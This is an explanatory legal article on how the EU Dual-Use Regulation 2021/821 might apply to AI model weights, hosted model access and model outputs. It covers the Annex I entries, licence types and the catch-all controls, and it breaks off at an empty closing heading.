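# The EU Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) and export control of AI models

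## What does the EU Dual-Use Regulation control, and who decides?

The EU Dual-Use Regulation, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), is the European Union's law on exporting goods, software and technology that have both civil and military uses. Typical examples are machine tools, lasers, encryption software and certain toxins. An exporter needs a licence, which the regulation calls an authorisation, to send a listed item out of the Union. The rules bind all 27 member states directly, but national authorities administer them. Because the rules were not written with artificial intelligence models in mind, whether they cover a model depends on how their general terms apply to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which together with its architecture make up the working model) and to paid access to a model that stays on its provider's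 servers.

Article 2 of the Regulation defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses. The definition also covers anything that could help someone design, make or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or a missile to carry one. It is wide enough to include an ordinary laptop and, very likely, a general-purpose language model. A dual-use item usually requires a licence only if it also appears in Annex I, the Union's common control list.

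### The 2021 recast

The regulation replaced Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009, which the EU had already amended several times. It is called a recast because it combines the old law and its changes in a single new text. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a replacement in 2016. According to a European Sources Online timeline, Parliament and Council negotiators reached an informal deal on 9 November 2020, both bodies approved it the following spring, and the regulation entered into force on 9 September 2021.

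The recast introduced controls on cyber-surveillance items, meaning dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. It also set common rules for technical assistance, such as training, advice or help with repairs. The legislators added these rules because, in their view, the Lisbon Treaty had made clear that cross-border assistance is a matter for Union law. The recast added no new categories to Annex I, the control list, according to the Dutch law firm De Brauw (2021).

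The European Commission is reviewing how the Regulation has worked and must report its findings by 10 September 2028. Its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026.

### Annex I and how to read it

Under Article 3, exporting any item in Annex I to any destination outside the Union requires an authorisation. The annex holds over 1,800 items, according to the European Commission's annual licensing report, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). They fall into ten categories: nuclear materials (0), special materials (1), materials processing (2), electronics (3), computers (4), telecommunications and information security (5), lasers and sensors (6), avionics and navigation (7), marine equipment (8), and aerospace and propulsion (9).

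Each entry has a code that shows its category, the kind of item and, generally, which international body's list it comes from, according to AEB, a company that sells export control software. In 1E002, for example, 1 is the category for special materials, E means technology, and 002 falls in the range for the Wassenaar Arrangement. The other letters are A for systems, equipment and components; B for test, inspection and production equipment; C for materials; and D for software. The last three digits are 001 to 099 for Wassenaar, 101 to 199 for the Missile Technology Control Regime, 201 to 299 for the Nuclear Suppliers Group and 301 to 399 for the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons.

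Most of Annex I copies what these four groups of states have agreed. Wassenaar, which works by consensus, covers conventional arms and a broad range of dual-use items, so it is the regime most relevant to computing. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes the November 2025 update as the first to go beyond the regimes' lists. According to the recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), all member states had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The entries for these items have numbers in the 500s. One of them, 3B501, covers semiconductor manufacturing equipment. The Commission expanded it in the latest version of the annex, which has been in force since 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*.

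The letters that matter for a model are D (software) and E (technology), because a model is not a physical thing. General notes at the front of the annex limit both. The General Technology Note limits E entries to technology required to develop, produce or use listed goods, and exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. The General Software Note exempts software in the public domain, as well as software that shops sell without restriction for users to install themselves, except information-security products.

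An item not listed in Annex I can still need an authorisation under a catch-all control, which depends on the item's intended use or user. Article 4 covers unlisted items that may be used for weapons of mass destruction, for certain military purposes in countries under an arms embargo, or in illegally exported military goods. Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations.

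### What counts as an export, and who the exporter is

Article 2(2) gives "export" four meanings. Three come from customs law and concern goods: the ordinary export procedure, re-export, and outward processing, where goods leave the Union for work abroad. The fourth, point (d), covers the "transmission of software or technology by electronic media", including email, fax and telephone, to a destination outside the Union's customs territory. It also covers "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people or companies outside that territory, and describing controlled technology to someone abroad over the phone. Transfers under point (d) are usually called intangible transfers because nothing physical crosses a border, and they involve no customs office.

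Making a file available is broader than sending it. If an engineer in Berlin emails a controlled design file to a colleague in São Paulo, she transmits it. If she instead leaves the file on a server in Frankfurt and gives the colleague the password, she makes it available, and on the wording of point (d) that is already an export, even if the colleague never downloads it. The definition depends on the recipient's location, not nationality, so handing the same file to a Brazilian colleague in the Berlin office is not an export under point (d). The definition does not mention the harder case of a colleague in São Paulo who can run a program on the Frankfurt server but can never obtain a copy of it.

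The legislators foresaw some trouble with remote computing. In Recital 11 of the explanatory preamble, they call for general or global licences, or "harmonised interpretations", for certain transmissions, "such as transmissions to a cloud". Basic terms were still under discussion three years after the regulation took effect. According to the European Commission, the subjects it discussed with national experts in 2024 included intangible transfers of technology, technical assistance controls and the definition of "exporter".

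For goods, the exporter is normally whoever holds the contract with the foreign recipient and has the power to send the items out of the Union. For an intangible transfer, the exporter is the person or company that decides to transmit the software or technology or to make it available. According to De Brauw, the recast added the making-available part. Individuals can be exporters too. EUR-Lex's official plain-language summary, *Dual use export controls*, expressly includes researchers, and a traveller with a dual-use item in personal baggage also qualifies.

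Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) explains that the recast extends the controls to non-EU operators who export from EU territory. Such an operator applies for an individual licence in the member state where the items are located. This rule is harder to apply to a file with copies in several countries' data centres than to physical goods in one place.

### The four kinds of licence

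The regulation provides for four types of export authorisation. The values below are those that the European Commission reports for 2024.

| Type | Who issues it | What it covers | Value authorised in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | National authority | One exporter and one end-user or consignee abroad, for one or more items | EUR 24 billion |
| Global | National authority | One exporter and a type or category of item, for one or more end-users or countries | EUR 36.5 billion |
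| National general | Member state, under its own law | Any exporter based in that state who meets the conditions | EUR 1 billion |
| EU general | The regulation itself, in Annex II | Any exporter who meets the conditions, for specified destinations | EUR 9 billion |

Individual and global licences normally last up to two years, but an authority can issue either kind for up to four years for a large project. An applicant for an individual licence must usually supply an end-use statement, and a company with a global licence must normally run an internal compliance programme, a set of procedures for screening its own transactions.

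Under a general authorisation, nobody assesses the transaction beforehand. The exporter checks that the conditions apply, notifies or registers with the national authority, and ships. There are eight EU general authorisations. EU001, by far the most used, covers exports to the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. EU007 covers technology transfers within a corporate group. A European company can therefore often send software on the control list to an American customer under EU001.

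Member states authorised EUR 77.6 billion of dual-use trade in 2024, equivalent to 3% of the Union's goods exports to the rest of the world and up from EUR 71 billion in 2023. The value of actual shipments may differ because global licences often carry estimated or open-ended amounts. The 2024 total covers 133,470 authorisations and notifications. EU general authorisations account for 89,388 of them, national general authorisations for 23,406 and individual licences for 18,549.

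Authorities refused 487 transactions, worth EUR 0.2 billion, or about one for every 38 individual licences they granted. Comparing the refusals with all 133,470 entries makes refusal look rarer than it is, because most of those entries involved no application to refuse.

Physical goods dominate the licensing figures, and nuclear materials, facilities and equipment are the largest category of individual licences by value. But authorities also routinely license software and technology. Technology for nuclear facilities accounted for EUR 2.1 billion of individual licences in 2024, and software for telecommunications and information security made up 8% of global licences by number.

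### National authorities and the Commission

The competent authority of the member state where the exporter is based, not the Commission, decides on applications for individual and global licences, and it can later suspend or revoke a licence. It must weigh international commitments, sanctions, foreign and security policy, the intended end-use and the risk that the item will end up with someone else. A licence granted by one member state is valid throughout the Union's customs territory.

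National authorities also interpret the terms, subject to the courts. If a company is unsure whether a file falls under a D entry, or whether putting it on a shared server is an export, its national authority will answer. The Commission can issue guidelines and recommendations, and it chairs the Dual-Use Coordination Group, where national representatives discuss such questions. The regulation does not empower the Commission to decide them for a particular exporter.

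The European Commission's strongest power is to amend the annexes, within limits and provided that neither the Parliament nor the Council objects. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists seven uses of this delegated power up to December 2025. Six updated the control list, and one, in May 2022, removed Russia from the destinations open to EU general authorisations.

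Some rules stop member states from undercutting each other. An authority that refuses a licence must tell the others. If another authority then receives an application for an essentially identical transaction, it must consult the one that refused. It may still grant the licence, but it must notify the other states and the Commission and explain why. An objection is binding when a company applies for an individual licence in one member state, the goods are in another, and the destination is outside the EU001 group.

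The law still varies somewhat between member states because the regulation leaves several choices to national legislation. One is whether to require a licence under Article 4 when an exporter merely has grounds for suspicion about how an unlisted item will be used. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) shows that 15 member states have adopted this stricter rule, and Belgium has done so in part. Germany, France and the Netherlands are among the 11 that have not.

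Member states can also restrict items not listed in Annex I for reasons of public security or human rights, and can draw up national control lists to do so. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports the latest compilation of these lists, from July. Once the Commission has published a national list, another member state can require a licence for an item on it, but only after telling the exporter that the item may serve a use of concern.

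Enforcement is also national. Each member state sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", so the penalty for a breach depends on where it happens. Across the Union, the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administered the controls in 2024, an average of about 15 per country, and authorities carried out 1,353 compliance audits. According to the European Commission, reported infringements rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, and penalties from 122 to 144. The Commission does not explain the increase, which could equally reflect better detection or worse compliance.

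## Are AI model weights on the EU control list, and could they be added?

Annex I does not appear to list AI models or model weights. The version the European Commission adopted in September 2025 does not mention them in Category 4 (computers), where an entry would most naturally belong, or in the list of defined terms. AEB's summary of the items added in the current version, which include chipmaking equipment and a ceramic powder, includes no models. The US list had an entry for model weights from January 2025 until November 2026.

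One of the software or technology entries attached to listed goods could still cover a model indirectly, even though none of those entries mentions AI models.

### Software or technology?

The annex defines software as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A program is a set of ordered instructions for carrying out a process, which a computer can execute either as they stand or after conversion. Technology is "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of goods". It can take the form of technical data, and the annex's examples include blueprints, formulae, algorithms, tables and "models". Given the other examples, "models" probably means engineering models.

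A weights file on its own does not fit the definition of software well. It holds billions of numbers but no instructions, and a separate program has to read the numbers and do the arithmetic. Its form is closer to a very large table, which would make it technical data, a form of technology. But technology must also be necessary for developing, producing or using goods, and the weights of a general chatbot are not necessary for any particular goods. They are necessary for the program that runs them, and the annex sometimes controls technology for software. Entry 4E001.a does this, but only for software that is itself on the list.

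Weights shipped with the code that runs them form an executable package, so "software" is the natural label. Bare weights seem better read as technical data, if they fit any category, though one could argue that they too are software because anyone who knows the architecture can convert them into something executable. The annex does not settle the point. Kolja Brockmann, a senior researcher at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, wrote in a 2026 analysis that states may control models, algorithms and training data under either heading.

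Classifying a model as software or technology rarely affects whether it needs a licence, since both categories normally require a link to an item on the control list. The classification matters more for the exemptions, which differ between the two.

### How close the link must be

The usual condition for controlling software is that it was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, a phrase Annex I does not define. According to SIPRI, software meets this condition if it enables a specific function in a controlled item or allows the item to reach particular technical parameters. Some states apply the condition more strictly than others, so one national authority might require a licence for a model when another would not.

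The word "modified" matters for AI because developers usually fine-tune a general model (train it further on specialised data) rather than build one from scratch for a single machine. Fine-tuning is modification on any ordinary reading, so a model that began as a general one can still meet the condition.

To be controlled, technology must be "required" for the listed goods. The annex defines this as covering only the part of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or extending the controlled performance levels", characteristics or functions of those goods. Different goods may share the same required technology, and under the General Technology Note it stays controlled even when it can also be used for unlisted goods. However, "peculiarly" is a demanding test, and information that helps with almost everything is unlikely to meet it.

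In a SIPRI analysis, Brockmann applies these conditions to the stages of building a model. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that most would not count as "required", even where the finished model is controlled. Raw training data is not inherently enabling either, but developers build more of the intended purpose into it as they select, label, restructure and augment it. Many arms producers curate their own data or commission a proprietary set, which makes it easier to show that the data or the model is "required", or that the resulting software is "specially designed".

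This is a good way to find evidence of purpose, but the definition of "required" depends on performance. A company could carefully curate a naval data set and still end up with a poor model that adds nothing to a sonar's listed characteristics. Brockmann accepts that the method does not replace a traditional assessment of the item. It also helps little with off-the-shelf models, which a weapons maker can build into a system even though nobody designed them for it.

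### Exemptions and open-weight models

Software or technology is "in the public domain" if it has been made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright alone does not count as a restriction. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. If the licence also allows anyone to pass them on, the model is exempt from both the software and the technology entries. As worded, the exemption covers even a model tuned for listed equipment.

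Some open-weight licences are more restrictive. A ban on passing the weights to certain countries or companies restricts dissemination, and could take the model outside the exemption. The answer is less clear for a licence that limits what people may do with the model but lets them share it freely, though the text favours exemption because the definition concerns dissemination and does not mention use.

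The public-domain exemption covers material that is already available, so it does not cover a model before its first upload. If the model met one of the list's entries, sending it to a hosting service outside the Union could require a licence, even if the developer meant to publish it the next day.

The exemption for basic scientific research is narrower. It covers work that aims mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles and is "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Findings about how neural networks learn might qualify, but a model trained as a product would not. The exemption applies only to technology, so a university cannot rely on it to export a runnable model that meets a software entry.

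The exemption for generally available software has no equivalent for technology. The exemption covers online sales, so a downloadable application that contains a small model could qualify. A closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, would not qualify if customers only use it on the provider's servers, because they install nothing.

### The nearest entries

One entry in Category 4, 4A004.b, uses the word "weights". It covers neural computers, which the annex describes as devices that mimic neurons and have a "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" between their components. A language model running on ordinary processors does in software what the entry requires the hardware to do, so the entry does not cover it. Entry 3A001.a.9, for neural network integrated circuits, also covers hardware.

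The entries on intrusion software come closer to covering model weights. The annex defines intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal execution so that the program runs externally provided instructions. Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software, and entry 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software. Category 4 does not list intrusion software itself.

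4D004 is the Category 4 entry most likely to cover a language model today. It probably covers a model that a company has fine-tuned to produce working exploits that evade antivirus software. It probably doesn't cover a general model that can write an exploit when asked, because nobody specially designed or modified that model for the task.

Entry 4E001.c may have a lower threshold for control. Unlike 4E001.a, it does not refer to the General Technology Note, which contains the word "required". Read literally, 4E001.c therefore follows the general definition, under which technology need only be "necessary" for developing intrusion software. But an exporter could argue that the note applies to every technology entry in Categories 1 to 9, whether or not the entry mentions it.

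Entry 4E001.c has two exceptions for security researchers. The first is "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them. The second is "cyber incident response", which means exchanging necessary information about an incident with those dealing with it. Authorities may still check that an exporter qualifies. Neither exception applies to 4D004, whose only exception is for certain software updates that the system's owner or administrator has authorised. If a firm sends a foreign vendor a report on a flaw, 4E001.c does not control the report. If the firm sends the exploit-writing model that found the flaw, it is exporting software and cannot use the disclosure exception.

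The list also covers the chips that run and train large models. Since November 2025, entry 3A501.a.16 has applied to integrated circuits with a "total processing performance" of 6,000 or more. An exporter calculates this figure as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

and adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions, and the factor of 2 counts each as two operations. A chip that performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second reaches the threshold exactly. Entry 4A507 covers computers that contain such chips.

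The September 2026 update went further, adding some advanced computing circuits and electronic assemblies, including chips with one or more digital processing units, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update had to pass a two-month scrutiny period in the Parliament and the Council. AEB reports that it is now in force as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288.

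The software and technology entries for this hardware hardly apply to models. In the 2025 text, 4D001.a covers software specially designed or modified to develop or produce 4A507 computers. A model tuned to design such computers might fall under it, but one that only runs on them does not. Entry 4E001.a also covers technology for the "use" of the computers, which includes operation, but model weights are not "required" in the annex's sense because a server reaches its listed processing speed whichever weights are loaded on it. Neither AEB nor The Brussels Times mentions a change on this point in 2026.

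### Three models, test by test

A developer who has published the weights of a general-purpose language model under a licence that allows redistribution needs no export licence under Annex I. No entry in the Annex names such a model. The model is software if it comes with code to run it, and otherwise technical data at most. It was not designed for a listed item, and it is not peculiarly responsible for the performance of one. Even if it were, the public-domain exemption would exempt it from control.

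A closed general-purpose model is also uncontrolled because it has no link to any listed item, but the exemption for published weights does not cover it. If the Commission added an entry for powerful models, exporting closed weights would require a licence, while published weights would stay exempt unless the Commission also changed the general notes. This difference is odd if the concern is what a model can do, although a licence requirement achieves little once anyone can download the weights.

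Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to operate a sonar system listed in Category 6 and to classify its echoes. Because the company has specially modified the model for that sonar, the model is a strong candidate for control as software. The exporter must check the exact software entry, because entries differ in scope. Entry 4D001.a, for example, covers software for the development and production of computers but not for their use. If the relevant sonar entry covers use, or lists this kind of processing, the model needs a licence.

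If the company sends only the weights, and the authority treats them as technology, they are controlled only if they help the sonar reach or extend its listed performance. Weights that improve detection might do this, but not weights that only draft the operator's log. The file is private and not on retail sale, so neither of those exemptions applies. Another exemption covers the minimum compiled code needed to operate an item whose export an authority has already licensed. It could cover basic control software, but a model that improves the sonar probably goes beyond the minimum. If the sonar is designed for military use, the exporter would have to check the EU's separate Common Military List.

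### How an entry could be added

The European Commission amends Annex I under Article 17 of the regulation, but it cannot add items solely because it considers them dangerous. According to the recitals of the 2025 update, decisions on which items to control belong within "the framework of internationally agreed dual-use controls". For computing, that mainly means the Wassenaar Arrangement, which operates by consensus, so a single member, such as Russia, can block an entry.

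The Commission addressed this problem in its White Paper on Export Controls of 24 January 2024. According to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*, the Commission sought a way to list items that certain members had blocked but others supported, and identified Article 17(1) as a possible route. In the 2025 update, it used that article to list the entries numbered in the 500s. On 23 May 2025, the member states told the Commission of their shared commitments, and the entries were in force by 15 November. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes the entries as a response to risks that EU member states agreed to address but on which the regimes could not reach unanimity.

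Crowell & Moring's *European Commission revises dual-use list* (2025) notes that many of the changes already had a US counterpart. Bollhalder's *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste* (2026) reports that the Commission's September 2026 update again includes EU controls that go beyond the regimes.

An entry for weights could be added the same way if all 27 member states committed to controlling them. Its legal basis would be weaker than for the chips if no group of Wassenaar members had backed the idea first, because the White Paper dealt with items that already had such support. If the member states did not all agree, it would be safer for the Parliament and the Council to amend the regulation itself, which takes much longer.

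The Commission's power to amend the list ran for an initial five years from 9 September 2021. In July 2026 the Commission argued for a tacit extension of another five years. It decided on the latest update on 14 September, after the first term had ended. That update has entered into force, which suggests that the extension took effect.

A single member state can act sooner by putting weights on its national control list under Article 9. According to Global Sanctions, such a list applies to exports to every destination outside the Union's customs territory unless an entry provides otherwise. But most transfers within the Union need no licence, so until other member states use Article 10 to require licences for the same item, a company could copy a weights file to one of them in minutes and export it from there.

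### What an entry might cover

Brockmann's SIPRI analysis suggests that Wassenaar or the EU could list specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition systems, but does not propose a general entry for AI models. The entries for those technologies would also set parameters for the related software and technology. An exporter could then compare a model or data set with a stated figure instead of having to argue, as it does today, about what "specially designed" means. Brockmann also wants governments to publish how they interpret the existing terms and to name the uses of AI that should trigger controls, such as integration in fully autonomous weapons.

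The reason for keeping controls narrow is that, in Brockmann's view, controlling every transfer of widely applicable models and training data would seriously disrupt AI development and ordinary commerce. But narrow controls leave out the most capable general models, which may be able to do the sensitive task without being tuned for it. Either approach would be difficult to enforce. Authorities cannot easily see electronic transfers, so they depend on specialised audits and digital forensics, and some companies and researchers do not realise that they are exporters.

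Both sides can use the European Commission's evaluation of the regulation to make their case. In its consultation notice, the Commission recalls that the 2021 law was meant to address technological advances and prevent dangerous exports, but also to reduce the burden on businesses and support legitimate trade. It ran separate surveys for businesses and researchers, the two groups that adding weights to the control list would affect most directly.

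## Can the EU control a model, or access to it, without listing it?

The EU can require a licence for an unlisted AI model, but only when someone connects a particular export to one of a few harmful uses. Article 4 of the regulation deals with weapons, Article 5 with covert surveillance and Article 8 with technical assistance. None of these articles depends on how capable the model is. It is also unclear whether a provider exports anything when customers only send prompts to a model on a European server.

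### Weapons uses under Article 4

Under Article 4, an exporter needs a licence to export an unlisted dual-use item if a national authority has told the exporter that the item is or may be meant, even in part, for one of three uses.

The broadest category is use "in connection with" chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or with making, maintaining or storing missiles that can deliver them. It applies to every destination outside the Union. A model would qualify if a laboratory wanted it for planning the synthesis of a nerve agent, even if the staff also used it for routine office work.

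The military end-use control is narrower, because the purchasing or destination country must be under an arms embargo imposed by the Council of the EU, the Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe or the UN Security Council. The item must also go into a listed military item, serve as production, test or analytical equipment for such items, or be an unfinished product in a plant that makes them. A vision model built into a drone's targeting system would meet this definition, but a chatbot that an embargoed country's army uses to plan supply convoys probably would not. A model that checks designs in a tank factory is a borderline case, because it does analytical work but is hardly "equipment", which is listed separately from software in Annex I.

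In his SIPRI analysis, Brockmann suggests that states could extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and end users where AI models might be misused or diverted. That could close part of this gap.

The remaining use is as a part or component of a military item illegally exported from a member state. An example would be an updated target-recognition model for a drone that left Italy without a licence.

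Electronic transfers count as exports only if they involve software or technology, and bare weights fit neither definition comfortably. Weights that a laboratory needs to develop a weapon fit the definition of technology better, because they look more like information necessary for developing goods. The exemption for published material is in the notes to Annex I, and Article 4 does not repeat it. On the wording alone, sending openly available weights to a known weapons laboratory could therefore need a licence, even though the laboratory could download them itself. A developer who posts weights publicly will rarely know of any such recipient.

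### Informed, aware or merely suspicious

The licence requirement applies once an authority has informed the exporter, and the authority need only believe that the item "may be" meant for the use in question. An exporter who already knows of the use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explain what "aware" means throughout the regulation. An exporter is aware only if it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse, and the mere possibility of misuse is not enough. But the exporter must take steps to learn enough to assess the risk, so it cannot stay ignorant on purpose.

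According to the European Commission, suspicion alone triggers a licence requirement only in the 15 member states that have adopted the stricter rule in Article 4(3), and in the Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia. A Swedish developer with grounds to suspect that a customer builds missiles therefore needs a licence to send it a model, while a German or French developer with the same suspicion doesn't need one unless it learns more or its authority intervenes.

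Much therefore depends on the authorities, because they may have intelligence about a customer, while the seller of a general-purpose model often has little idea what that customer will do with it. An authority would find it harder to use Article 4 to block all foreign access to a powerful model, the kind of block the US Commerce Department imposed on one company in June 2026. The authority would have to point to an intended use, and a model's ability to help build a weapon does not show that anyone intends to use it that way.

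### Covert surveillance under Article 5

Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that are or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights and international humanitarian law, even if the destination is not under an arms embargo. Exporters must notify the national authority if they are aware, "according to [their] due diligence findings", of such a use. Nine member states, and Belgium in part, also require a licence when the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use.

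The definition in Article 2(20) is hard to meet because it requires that the item be "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people. Under the Commission's guidelines of October 2024 (Recommendation 2024/2659), covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the item's development and design, though the item may have other uses. A general language model does not meet this test, even if a secret police force uses it to summarise intercepted messages.

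A model tuned to pick out dissidents from their messages might count as a cyber-surveillance item under Article 2(20), which covers items "specially designed" for covert surveillance. The vendor could argue that nobody designed the underlying model for spying, and that the definition omits the words "or modified", which appear in many Annex I entries. The better answer is probably that the tuned version is the product and that its main purpose is surveillance.

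According to the guidelines, surveillance is covert when the people affected cannot objectively expect it and so have no chance to avoid it or change their behaviour. Surveillance in a public place can be covert if someone uses the data for purposes that the people affected do not know about.

The item must also monitor, extract, collect or analyse data from information and telecommunication systems. Any one of these functions is enough, so a model that only analyses data gathered by other equipment can qualify. An ordinary street camera does not meet the definition because it does not take its data from such a system. Software that searches stored footage could meet it, and so could a whole system that combines cameras with AI.

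According to the Council of the European Union, facial and emotion recognition technologies do not automatically qualify as cyber-surveillance items, because they have other uses, such as confirming someone's identity. They may qualify if they can monitor or analyse stored video, but the exporter must still examine whether the software was specially designed for covert surveillance. Warning signs include marketing that mentions covert use, reports that others have misused a similar product, and a buyer with close ties to a repressive government.

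The European Commission reports 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations in 2024. Authorities granted 293 licences and refused 13, compared with 330 and 20 in 2023. These figures cover both listed and unlisted items. Telecommunications interception systems (233), communication monitoring software (46) and intrusion software (18), which all have entries in Annex I, account for 297 of the applications. The other 23 cover all remaining items, so Article 5 can account for only a small part of the total.

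Article 5 also allows something close to an informal list. If all member states agree that essentially identical transactions need a licence, the Commission publishes the items and, where appropriate, the destinations. This would give exporters of similar surveillance models a clear warning.

### Help and advice under Article 8

The regulation defines technical assistance as technical support related to repairs, development, manufacture, assembly, testing or maintenance, "or any other technical service". It can include instruction, advice, training or consulting, including by electronic means. Helping a foreign customer fine-tune a model, or advising it on preparing the data, is technical assistance in the ordinary sense of these words.

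Under Article 8, technical assistance can require a licence only if it relates to items listed in Annex I and those items are or may be meant for one of the Article 4 uses. Annex I does not list general-purpose models, so advice on tuning one is normally outside Article 8. Advice on tuning a model that controls a listed machine tool could fall under Article 8 if the tool will make missile parts.

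The EU may also be able to control work on an unlisted model through hardware, because the advanced chips and computers that train large models are now listed. An engineer who helps an arms factory in an embargoed state run a cluster of these computers arguably provides assistance related to listed items, even though the resulting model is unlisted. The factory would still have to use the computers for a purpose that meets the definition of military end use.

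Article 8 does not mention the repression covered by Article 5. An EU consultant who teaches a foreign ministry to search intercepted calls for dissidents may therefore not need a licence under Article 8, although exporting software for the same job could need one under Article 5.

Member states can extend Article 8, which covers technical assistance, to unlisted items. According to the European Commission, Ireland, Croatia, Italy, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden have done so, along with Flanders. The Dutch measure bans assistance for weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that deliver them. All except the Netherlands also have a rule for providers who merely suspect an Article 4 use. The Commission does not name Germany, but Germany's own foreign trade ordinance has provisions on technical assistance.

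Article 8 exempts help to the countries covered by the general licence EU001, such as the United States and Japan, or to their residents. It also exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research, the official work of member states' authorities, and the minimum help needed to install, run or repair an item licensed for export.

Assistance can take place entirely within the EU, because it includes help that an EU company gives to "a resident of a third country temporarily present" there. The test is residence, not nationality, so help given at a Munich workshop to a visiting engineer who lives in Brazil is covered, but help given to a Brazilian citizen who lives in Munich is not.

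### Does answering a prompt export the model?

Sending weights outside the EU is an export if they count as software or technology, whether they go to a customer or to a data centre. *Software in der Exportkontrolle* (Belkaceme, 2023), a guide from the Stuttgart chamber of commerce, gives the example of a German company that uploads listed software to a server in Singapore. The upload is an export and needs a licence, though it would normally not need one if the server were in the EU.

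Access to a model is harder to control than the model itself, because the weights stay where they are and only prompts and answers cross the border. Control depends on whether the provider is "making available" software to the customer in the sense of Article 2(2)(d).

German guidance supports a broad reading of what counts as an export. Belkaceme reports that BAFA, the German licensing authority, considers software available when someone outside the EU has an unrestricted possibility of accessing it. Belkaceme concludes that a right to use hosted software is enough, even without a download, because a customer who can use the software at any time is in practice as well placed as one who possesses it. The University of Magdeburg's leaflet *Nutzung von Cloud-Diensten im Kontext des Außenwirtschaftsrechts* (2025) likewise treats it as an export when people from non-EU countries can access software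 or technology in the cloud. On this view, a German firm that sells a customer in São Paulo access to its model is exporting the model.

The same guidance contains the best argument against that conclusion. Belkaceme describes making software available as handing it over so that one can no longer control or prevent later access. A model provider keeps that control, because it can close a customer's account, limit its use or filter the answers. A customer who only sends prompts also cannot remove the safeguards, retrain the model or copy it, as a customer who holds the weights could. Hosted access is closer to possession for bookkeeping software, one of Belkaceme's examples, because using the program is most of what a buyer wants.

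US lawyers have debated a similar question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) argues that remote use does not "release" a model under US rules, because the user never sees its weights or source code. The essay also considers distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. If a customer can rebuild much of a model this way, access begins to look like a slow transfer of the model. The essay replies that under US law, sharing compiled software with a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled person can reverse-engineer the source code. That reply helps little in the EU, where the definition of software includes compiled programs. A better reply under EU law is that the provider sends only answers, and the customer creates the new weights abroad.

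For ordinary prompt-and-answer access, the narrow reading seems slightly better, since the customer receives only the software's output. The broad reading is stronger when a customer gets its own copy on a European server and can retrain it and switch off the filters. Neither reading is settled. The German guidance is not legally binding, even in Germany, and courts could disagree with it. A German provider would still be wise to assume that access is an export.

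### Can an answer be controlled technology?

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests a way around the question of access. US rules define technology as "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer could arguably be such information.

The argument carries over to EU law quite well, because Annex I defines technology in nearly the same words. The German leaflet *Immaterieller Technologietransfer (ITT)* classifies recorded information as technical data, a form of technology, and spoken or demonstrated knowledge as technical assistance. A model's written answer is recorded information, and sending it to a user outside the EU is a transmission by electronic media. This holds whether or not the provider has also exported the model. Rozenshtein's example is help with cyberattacks. The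 closest EU equivalent would be an answer explaining how to develop intrusion software, which entry 4E001.c might cover.

Most of a model's answers would not be controlled. Wrong answers fall outside the controls because they are not necessary for developing anything, and most list entries cover only technology that contributes specifically to the listed performance of the goods. Information in the public domain is usually exempt, so a model can repeat a published textbook. It is less clear whether the exemption covers an unpublished working design that a model puts together from public facts.

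Licensing is the larger difficulty. An exporter of technology is the person who "decides to transmit" it, but a provider decides to run a service and does not choose each answer. An application for an individual licence must normally identify the end-user, the destination and the end use, and the provider cannot describe answers to questions that users have not yet asked. According to Just Security, a US journal of national security law, the American rules present the same problem because they are designed for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties.

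The theory therefore gives providers a reason to block certain answers, but is a weak basis for requiring a licence for every foreign account. The Harvard Law Review essay raises a related objection to the US order, which targeted the models rather than particular answers. The theory would work better in the EU against a named customer. If an authority informed a provider that a particular laboratory wanted the model's answers for a chemical weapon, Article 4 could apply to those answers even if they matched no list entry.

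### Three customers of a German provider

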